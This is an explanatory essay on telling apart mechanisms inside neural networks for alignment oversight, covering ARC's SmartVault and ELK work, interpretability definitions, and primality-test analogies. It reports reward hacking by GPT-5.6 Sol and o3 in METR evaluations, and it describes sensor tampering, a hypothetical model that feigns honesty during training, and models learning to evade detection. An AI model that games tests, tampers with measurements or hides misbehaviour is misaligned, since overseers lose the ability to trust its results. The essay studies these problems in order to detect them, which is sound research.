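# Telling mechanisms apart inside neural networks for alignment oversight

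## Why the cause of a good-looking output matters

A neural network can produce the same output for different internal reasons. A model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer or found the answer key, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. The internal process that produces a network's output on a given input is called its *mechanism*. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, several proposals for keeping powerful systems under control depend on someone being able to tell mechanisms apart by examining the network. This requires a *discriminator*, an algorithm that takes an input and identifies which of two mechanisms produced the network's output.

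The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment, explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and has a diamond inside. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system works them instead. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate them. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video gets a high rating from this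 model.

Rating a plan by a video of its result is attractive because many useful plans would be too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still see whether the diamond is there. A plan can earn a high rating because the thief fails and the diamond stays where it is. It can also earn one by swapping the diamond for a fake, or by corrupting the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The last two are examples of *sensor tampering*, which means making measurements look good without bringing about the good state they are meant to measure.

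This can happen without the system wishing to deceive anyone. The search selects for high ratings, so it will tend to find tampering if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds that if people keep improving their measurements after each failure, the system may work well for a long time and then fail abruptly once it can corrupt the improved measurements too.

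Inspecting the video more closely does not help if two plans lead to the same predicted video. The predictor forecasts footage *v*(*a*) for plan *a*, and the rater gives that footage a rating *R*(*v*(*a*)). If plan *a*₁ guards the diamond, plan *a*₂ corrupts the camera, and *v*(*a*₁) = *v*(*a*₂), then *R*(*v*(*a*₁)) = *R*(*v*(*a*₂)) for every possible *R*, however skilled the rater is and however long they spend. The plans themselves differ, but looking at them would help only if the rater could work out what each plan would do, and the arrangement exists because people cannot do that.

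Christiano and his co-authors thought it sensible to install many independent sensors, since imperfect tampering might well leave a visible inconsistency between them. They were unwilling to rely on this approach, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because they thought a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI would be dangerously unstable. Mark Xu, one of the three co-authors, described an extreme case in an interview with Daniel Filan. He imagined an AI that has killed everyone except one person trapped in a box, and has hacked all the cameras and heartbeat monitors. The survivor could have access to every sensor humans ever made and still be unable to tell whether the others were alive. This case assumes the AI makes no mistakes in its tampering. ARC uses such cases because it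 wants methods that would work even in the worst one.

### Looking inside the network

If the sensors cannot show whether the diamond is still there, the predictor's computation might. Footage from a corrupted camera no longer follows what happens in the room, so to forecast it accurately, the predictor seemingly has to account for the corruption somewhere in its computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the difference as a change in why the footage looks the same. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. After a thief swaps in a good fake, the footage looks the same because the thief studied the diamond and made a copy.

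A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one input. When the SmartVault's predictor evaluates a guarding plan and a tampering plan, it uses the same weights for both, but the activations differ because the plans differ. Whoever runs the network can record all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled, and a large network has billions of weights.

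Researchers often interpret a network's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property from them. The simplest probe multiplies each activation in a list *h* by a learned coefficient from a list *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1: *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). To build a probe for tampering, a researcher would collect activations from plans known to tamper and plans known not to, then adjust *w* and *b* until *p* was high for the tampering plans and low for the rest.

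Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Suppose a detector gives two tampering plans scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest plans scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The tampering plan scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a tampering plan with an honest one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

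A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera, and the detector catches it but also flags 1% of the honest plans, it raises about a hundred false alarms for the one true alarm. The vault is a harder case still, because AUROC averages over randomly drawn cases, whereas a planner searches and may end up with the tampering plan that the detector misses.

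### Eliciting latent knowledge

A probe also needs labelled examples. People can label only the tampering they recognise, so the examples leave out tampering that fools them, which is the kind they most need to catch.

Christiano and colleagues called the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses internally but does not include in its output, and ELK aims to train a model to report it. Their starting proposal attaches a second output, the *reporter*, to the predictor. The reporter shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and answer the questions confidently. It may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that anyone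 would notice. The trainers adjust the reporter until its answers match the people's, and hope that it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault and people can no longer follow what happens.

That hope is reasonable, because the predictor must already represent the scene in some way, and translating this representation into words may be the most natural way to answer. But Christiano and colleagues described another way to get every training question right. They used a simplified model in which the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, recording what is there. The human net has coarser variables, such as the location of the diamond, with possible values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

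One possible reporter is the *direct translator*. It goes through the predictor's variables, finds the position of the diamond, and works out which human description fits that position. The other is the *human simulator*. It takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage, computes what a person would conclude from seeing them, and gives that as its answer. The two agree as long as people are right about what they see, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes plain with the question about the pedestal:

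| What the camera shows | What is really there | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | No diamond | Yes | No |

Training covers only cases that people judge correctly. In those cases the two reporters give identical answers, so they have the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and training on these data does not favor the direct translator. Mistakes by the labellers would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and therefore fits the labels better. If training produces a human simulator, the reporter is useless for its purpose, because it gives a reassuring answer about any plan that would fool a person watching the video.

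Rewarding reporters for more variable answers would not reliably select the direct translator. Its answers do vary between situations that look alike on camera, as the bottom row of the table shows, but ARC found a reporter that defeats this strategy by randomising its behaviour.

The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. ARC works by counterexample. If it finds one coherent story in which a training method fails, however unlikely, it looks for a better method. Christiano and colleagues granted that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but they saw no reason why mess would make honest reporting easier, and they would have found it odd if a method worked on messy predictors and failed on tidy ones. ARC does not expect trouble everywhere. It has proposed small artificial worlds as test cases, such as a grid in which a robot pushes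 rocks and a diamond around in front of two cameras. There it saw little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than an honest reporter, and it expected that simply training a classifier would work. So the difficulty, if real, probably depends on how much the predictor's way of representing the world differs from the human one.

ELK also assumes that the network contains a usable difference between the diamond being present and the camera being corrupted. ARC has hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, but this is a conjecture. If it holds, people might be able to detect tampering without labelled examples of it by using *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags inputs on which a model's output arises from a different mechanism than on trusted examples.

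### A score that depends on how the model earned it

The SmartVault is imaginary, but evaluators of AI models already face scores that they cannot interpret without knowing how the model got them. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts more than a hundred software tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The estimate therefore depends on which attempts count as successes.

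GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR followed its usual practice and counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR did not regard any of these estimates as robust, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measurements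 above 16 hours. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but they show how much a capability measurement can depend on whether the model's successes came from cheating.

METR did not say how it caught the cheating in this evaluation. Its standard procedure is to flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then have several people review the flagged runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering. The evidence METR describes consists of what the model wrote and did, and does not include readings of its activations.

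Reading the code a model writes can be enough to tell why its output looks good. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a calculation, and a scorer compared the result with a known correct one. o3's code searched the running program for the correct result, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The comparison could not reveal this because the returned answer was correct, but reading the code did.

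But reading transcripts can miss cheating. METR compared two ways of detecting it in runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). One flagged suspiciously high scores, and the other used a language model to review the runs. Together they found five genuine cheats, of which the first method caught three and the second caught four, and METR concluded that its counts might be serious underestimates. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that people had to check what they flagged. The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating and to use AI tools to help, since reading everything by hand can take too much time.

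METR's reviewers also had an advantage over the SmartVault's owner, because the cheats they found had left traces in the text or code. In 2025 METR expected these traces to become harder to interpret as models improved, especially if models did more of their reasoning outside readable language. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean transcript could then mean either that the model behaved well or that it hid its misbehaviour, just as the picture of the diamond has both a reassuring explanation and an alarming one. Can an algorithm determine from a network's internals which of two mechanisms produced a given output, using at most an amount of compute comparable to training or running the network? If no such algorithm exists in some cases, which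 methods of overseeing AI fail as a result, and what could still work in their place?

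## What counts as a distinct mechanism

A discriminator can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about which mechanism produced an output. That fact is easiest to state for a small logical circuit that computes *C*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) or *B*(*x*), which is 1 if at least one of the two conditions holds. When exactly one holds, the circuit outputs 1 because of that condition. Anyone with the circuit diagram can tell which one it was by reading the values on the wires that carry *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*).

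Even this circuit is awkward to analyze when both conditions hold. Switching off *A* alone leaves the output at 1, and so does switching off *B* alone, so testing one condition at a time would make it seem that neither matters. For oversight, if *B* stands for sensor tampering, the alarm should probably go off whenever *B*(*x*) = 1, whatever the value of *A*(*x*). But a general definition of "the mechanism" still has to cover inputs where both conditions hold.

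Neural networks do not have labelled parts, and the distinctions people care about are hard to state. Christiano listed some examples in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In each, a language model can produce the same behaviour in two ways. Given many cases where the behaviour arose in one way, the task is to tell whether it arose in the same way or the other way in a new case.

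| Behaviour | One mechanism | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story gets a factual question wrong | The model does not know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know it, or would lie |
| A person answers two versions of a question consistently | The model recognises that the questions are the same | The answers match by coincidence |
| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
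| The model says "yes" when asked if at least one of two propositions is true | It thinks the first is true | It thinks the second is true |
| The model puts one event at 12:03pm and another at 12:04pm | It thinks they happened a minute apart | It thinks someone scheduled the second for almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

The question about two propositions has the same form as *A* or *B*, but nobody can point to the wires. The descriptions rely on the word "thinks", which stands for some pattern in the activations that a researcher would still have to find. In the case of the consistent answers, one of the "mechanisms" is only a coincidence, so a detector would have to notice that the usual cause is missing.

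It is also unclear how finely to divide mechanisms. A diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set (the examples on which people assume the model behaves normally) contains no robberies, the defence is as new as the tampering, even though the owner is happy with the defence. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its method could classify both as equally suspicious.

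Dividing mechanisms too coarsely creates a different danger, because it can hide an anomaly from the overseer. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu described an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no during training, but is yes once after deployment. If the overseer treats this as a single mechanism, "check, then act on the answer", that operates throughout, there is no anomaly to detect. The overseer needs a description in which acting on a "yes" counts as something new, and it isn't obvious that facts about the network alone can settle which description to use.

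### Unusual inputs, outputs and mechanisms

ARC wants to detect when a model produces an output for new reasons, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that summarises the model's output on input *x*, such as whether the forecast footage shows a diamond, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input *x*\*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on the trusted set, and how much from new ones.

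If the SmartVault's owner paints the walls green and the predictor has never processed footage of a green room, the input is unusual. The predictor can still forecast the picture in the normal way, by tracking how light reflects off the objects in the room. If a thief takes the diamond in full view, the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal, which is an unusual output, but it produces that forecast in the same way. A plan that corrupts the camera may look like any other list of actions and lead to an ordinary picture of a diamond. In that case only the mechanism is unusual, and a detector that compares inputs or outputs with past ones could miss it while flagging the green walls.

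An unusual mechanism can use the same parts of the network as a normal one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must in order to survive. After deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the model's knowledge of the world and its planning. ARC hopes that the outputs vary for different reasons, with the model's beliefs about the video in training, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and with its strategy after deployment. A list of active neurons might not show this difference.

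### Definitions from interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that researchers often do not explicitly define the basic causal units that make up their mechanisms. Three ideas come closest to defining "mechanism".

The simplest is the circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs. To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove everything else and count how often the remaining part gives the same output as the whole network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds two requirements, that the circuit should localise the behaviour and that it should contain nothing unnecessary, and uses statistical tests to check six published circuits against all three. On this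 approach, two inputs share a mechanism if the same circuit accounts for the output on both. That would separate *A* from *B* if they used different neurons, but it could fail for the paperclip model, whose honest and dishonest predictions may use the same ones.

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm instead. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for the field. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a mapping from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, then tests the mapping by intervening. Suppose a network outputs 1 if *A* or *B* holds and 0 otherwise, and the researcher believes that a group of neurons holds the value of *A*. They run the network on an input where neither condition holds, and it outputs 0. Then they run it on an input where *A* holds, copy the group's activations into the earlier run,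 and let the computation continue. If the mapping is right, the output changes to 1. It should stay at 0 if they copy the activations from an input where only *B* holds. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA.

One algorithm can cover every input, so a successful mapping between the network and an algorithm does not by itself sort the inputs into kinds. To sort them, a researcher could read off the algorithm's variables on each input and count two inputs as sharing a mechanism if the same variables, with the same values, led to the output. This requires knowing where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions may not show this. A stricter version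 of the definition therefore assigns each variable its own separate block of the network.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. If a group of neurons matters only because it holds the value of *A*, its activations on one input should be interchangeable with its activations on any other input where *A* has the same value. Researchers make many such replacements, drawing activations at random from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check whether the network behaves as before. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model's ability to continue repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso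 and colleagues write that the method targets the information present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. By this standard, two inputs share a mechanism if their activations are interchangeable wherever the hypothesis says they should be.

ARC has considered causal scrubbing as an alternative to its own idea of an explanation, and expects both to face similar difficulties. All three definitions also depend on the researcher's choice of a circuit, an algorithm and mapping, or a hypothesis. If several choices pass the same test, they may imply different mechanisms for the same output.

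### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they searched for explanations in both of the ways interpretability researchers use.

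In one search, they started from circuits, running every possible subnetwork on its own and finding 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the other search, they started from algorithms. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas of the depth they considered, looking for groups of neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such mappings, with some for each formula. By the field's own test, the network therefore perfectly implemented two different algorithms, and in several places.

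When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks where they found no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are underestimates because they had to skip the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

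A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Searching the whole network was not feasible, but it must contain at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very far from a large language model. A model that must perform thousands of tasks with limited capacity may allow fewer rival explanations, as the experiment with several gates suggests. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why. The non-uniqueness is also a general feature of the definition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a fixed network and a fixed algorithm, more than one mapping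 between them can be valid.

### Mappings that fit any network

The mappings themselves can cause the trouble. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as researchers allow more complicated mappings. Information in a network rarely sits in single neurons, so researchers usually apply an invertible function φ to a layer's activations *h* and look for the algorithm's variables in separate entries of φ(*h*). To intervene on a variable, they replace its entries with those from another input and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. Most work restricts φ to linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

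Sutter and colleagues proved, under four further assumptions, that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and different inputs must give different activations at every layer. Every layer must also have some activations that lead to each possible output, and the network must have room to arrange the algorithm's steps in order. These conditions are fairly mild, though they can fail in some networks.

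Roughly, the theorem holds because if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough φ can in effect recognise the input and compute from it whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem establishes only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such mappings in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task in which the model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm picks the answer based on the order of the names. Of the models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear φ they could also align the algorithm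 with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. Untrained models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, a small network with random weights reached an IIA above 80%.

An untrained network has no mechanism for working out who received what, so a high IIA under an unrestricted mapping is poor evidence that a mechanism exists. Sutter and colleagues exposed the problem by testing the mappings on names that had not appeared in training, where the IIA was low. A mapping that carries over to new kinds of input therefore deserves more trust. But an overseer cannot easily run this check on tampering that nobody can recognise, which is where it matters most.

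Restricting φ to linear functions helps but does not solve the problem. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings approached a perfect score only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. This seems to be how a valid measurement should behave, but Sutter and colleagues could not formalize that intuition, and the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more expressive mapping, the subject's gender appeared to control whether a verb was singular or plural.

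Researchers also don't know whether networks store everything important linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, which gives some support for allowing only linear mappings. It also described small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. If a model represented tampering that way, an overseer who allowed only linear mappings could miss it. But if the overseer allowed any mapping, they could "find" tampering even in a network with random weights.

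### Whether oversight needs a unique explanation

One reply is that this matters little for safety. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to be useful, for example by letting people predict or control the network's behavior. An overseer would not need the one true account of how the predictor works if all the acceptable accounts agreed about which inputs are normal.

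Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but those explanations might still sort every input the same way. Their totals therefore don't measure how often rival explanations would disagree about whether to raise an alarm.

But explanations that match on every output can imply different mechanisms. XOR is an example. It can be written as (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*), in which case the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1 but through different branches. It can also be written as (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*), in which case "*a* or *b*" is 1 and "*a* and *b*" is 0 for both inputs, so the intermediate values are identical. Suppose the trusted set contains (1, 0) but not (0, 1). An overseer who uses the first formula would flag (0, 1) as a new mechanism, and an overseer who uses the second would let it through.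 Checking more outputs would not settle who was right, because the two formulas always give the same output.

An overseer could respond by trusting no single explanation, and the Alignment Research Center proposes such a rule for effects with several possible reasons. The overseer chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of the effect that bad reasons could account for on the trusted set. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect is then "plausibly good". If even one plausibly good set fails to explain a new case, the overseer treats the case as abnormal. Suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29% and 1% of the cases in which the diamond looks safe, and ε is 2%. The two common reasons together make a plausibly good set, so the overseer treats a new case as abnormal if it depends on the rare reason, but not if it depends on either common one.

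The rule relies on caution instead of agreement, so it raises false alarms about reasons that are rare but harmless. It also brings back the problem of unrestricted mappings. ARC notes that an explanation must keep or drop whole reasons. If it could accept or reject inputs one by one, then for any input, some plausibly good explanation would leave it out, and the overseer would have to flag everything. So the reply succeeds only if someone can say which explanations are allowed, which again requires an account of what a mechanism is.

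ARC does not yet have an account of what counts as a distinct mechanism. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that the group uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour, even for a single component of the model. Winer thought the hope of detecting good performance that comes from "the wrong mechanism" sounded sensible in English, but nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the problem aside while it worked on why models perform well.

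Without a definition of "distinct mechanism", people can always answer a counterexample to the claim that distinct mechanisms can be told apart by denying that its mechanisms were distinct. The Alignment Research Center has acknowledged this risk. The most informative test cases are therefore those where almost everyone would agree that there are two mechanisms. One example is a test for prime numbers that a number can pass either by being prime or through a series of arithmetical coincidences.

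## Whether distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently

Some composite numbers (products of smaller whole numbers) can pass the same primality test as primes, but for a different reason. Mathematicians fully understand both reasons and can now tell the two cases apart efficiently, but they had this test for many years before they found a better one. That delay matters for oversight because a method for telling mechanisms apart helps an overseer only if the overseer can find it.

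### Existence, learning and discovery

The claim that an algorithm can tell distinct mechanisms apart has at least three versions. This table lists them from weakest to strongest, and each implies the ones above it.

| Claim | What it asserts | What the overseer starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some efficient algorithm identifies the mechanism behind the output on any given input | Nothing, since the algorithm only has to exist |
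| Learning | Training can produce that algorithm | The model, and examples labelled with their mechanisms |
| Discovery | Some efficient procedure can produce that algorithm without labels | The model, and examples that are all normal |

In a comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton separated existence from something close to discovery. Existence means that there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input *x* and outputs the mechanism that model *M* uses on *x*. Discovery requires an efficient algorithm that takes *M* itself and outputs a program *P*, which then identifies the mechanism on each input. An overseer would want the algorithm that writes *P*, because knowing that such a program exists does not show how to build it. Benton suspected that even existence fails in full generality. But he thought it had to hold for sensor tampering if people were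 to have any chance of aligning an AI that could tamper, and he hoped that some special feature of tampering, though he was unsure what, would make discovery possible too.

Cryptography provides a case where a discriminator exists but nobody could learn it from labelled examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every input, and a pseudorandom function with a secret key *k* determines whether it uses mechanism *A* or mechanism *B*. Such a function is quick to compute with the key, but its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without it. A short program containing *k* can therefore identify the mechanism every time, while someone without *k* could study a million labelled inputs and still only guess at the next one.

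In an ordinary network, an observer could read the key *k* from the weights, or the chosen branch from the activations. Obfuscation could prevent this. ARC points out that most cryptographers believe any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so that a polynomial-time observer of the finished code can learn only its input-output behaviour. Here the network always outputs 1, which reveals nothing about *k*. A critic could still object that the scrambled network no longer has two mechanisms.

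Discovering a distinction without labels can also fail where learning it from labels succeeds, because a new kind of defence can look as suspicious as tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher gives the example of an AI that saves the diamond with a swarm of nanobots, a defence that appears in no trusted example. A classifier could plausibly learn to tell exotic defences from tampering if it had enough labelled examples of both. Without labels, the former researcher expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish, and nobody had an algorithm that could settle the disagreement.

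Probes have the same limitation. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise cause *A* on data in which cause *B* never occurs. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, says there is no reason to expect the probe to stop firing when *B* does occur.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* explains that without an efficient discriminator between good actions and tampering, no one could train a reporter to say whether people are safe, even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations.

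### Christiano's conjecture

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center's "plan A" relied on the conjecture that an efficient algorithm can distinguish any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano, writing for the center, guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of this conjecture was both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He considered that high enough to make the conjecture a priority.

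The 20% covers two conditions and is not Christiano's probability that people will be able to detect tampering. A formal version of the claim could be true but useless against tampering, for example if its definition of "distinct" did not separate tampering from ordinary prediction. The general claim could also be false because of some unusual circuit, while tampering remained easy to detect.

He took the conjecture seriously mostly because he had failed to find a function with two clearly distinct routes to the same output and no known efficient way to tell which route a given input took. It also seemed odd to him that a structure hidden in a circuit could affect what the circuit does without being detectable.

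Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules, fits that intuition well. In the Alignment Research Center's discussion of mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano imagined using an input to fill a 1,000 × 1,000 square in the middle of a 10,000 × 10,000 grid, then running the simulation for a million steps. The output is 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is ever alive. Usually that happens because a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, reaches the edge. Much more rarely, the cause is something else, such as a larger moving pattern called a medium-weight spaceship. Anyone who looks at the grid can tell which pattern reached the edge.

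Determinants make the intuition less convincing. Suppose the rows of an *n* × *n* matrix *X* stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a non-zero entry wherever a worker can do a job. A *perfect matching* gives every worker a different job that they can do. The determinant adds up one term for each possible assignment σ of workers to jobs:

det *X* = Σ_σ sgn(σ) · *X*[1, σ(1)] · *X*[2, σ(2)] · … · *X*[*n*, σ(*n*)],

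where sgn(σ) is +1 or −1. Any assignment that gives a worker an impossible job contributes zero, so a non-zero determinant proves that a perfect matching exists. But a computer can find the determinant by elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, without ever going through the assignments. It ends with proof that there is a matching and no matching to show for it. The hidden structure controls the output and remains implicit throughout.

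Two mechanisms can then produce a determinant of zero. In the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), both workers can do only the first job, so no matching exists. In the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), two matchings exist, but their terms cancel: 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0.

The overseer can still easily tell the two mechanisms apart by keeping the zeros in place, replacing the other entries with new random numbers, and recalculating the determinant. In the matrix with no matching, the determinant stays at zero whatever the numbers are. In the other matrix, just changing the 6 to a 5 makes it −2. Christiano's version uses large sparse matrices with entries from a large finite field (a number system that wraps around, like a clock), where accidental cancellation is extremely rare. The determinant example therefore undermines one argument for the conjecture, that hidden structure ought to be visible,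 but it also adds another case in which the mechanisms are easy to distinguish.

Christiano still thought the conjecture was probably false. It covers all circuits, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and few claims that broad are true. The failure to find counterexamples is also weak evidence when people cannot say precisely what would count as one. He had another doubt, about discovery, which came from primality testing, the example he thought most hopeless.

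### How a composite number passes the Fermat test

The notation *a* ≡ *b* (mod *n*) means that *a* and *b* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. To run the Fermat test on a number *n*, one picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and computes the remainder of *aⁿ* after division by *n*. The number passes if

*aⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *n*).

Every prime passes for every choice of *a*. For example, 7 passes with *a* = 3 because 3⁷ = 2,187 = 7 × 312 + 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. The number 15 fails with *a* = 2 because dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2. This proves that 15 is composite without producing either of its factors, just as the determinant proves that a matching exists without producing one.

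The test is fast because repeated squaring (*a*, *a*², *a*⁴, *a*⁸ and so on) reaches large powers in few steps. A 300-digit number needs only about a thousand squarings, whereas trying every possible factor would be infeasible.

Some composite numbers pass the test for a particular *a*, but they usually fail when a second value is tried. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with *a* = 2 and fails with *a* = 3. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

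To see why 561 passes, take one of its prime factors, *p*. If *p* does not divide *a*, Fermat's theorem gives *a*^(*p*−1) ≡ 1 (mod *p*). For the three factors, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ is a power of *a*^(*p*−1) in each case, which gives *a*⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1 (mod *p*). Multiplying by *a* gives *a*⁵⁶¹ ≡ *a* (mod *p*). If *p* does divide *a*, both sides are 0 mod *p* and the congruence still holds. Therefore 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a*, and so does their product, 561, which means 561 passes the test for every *a*.

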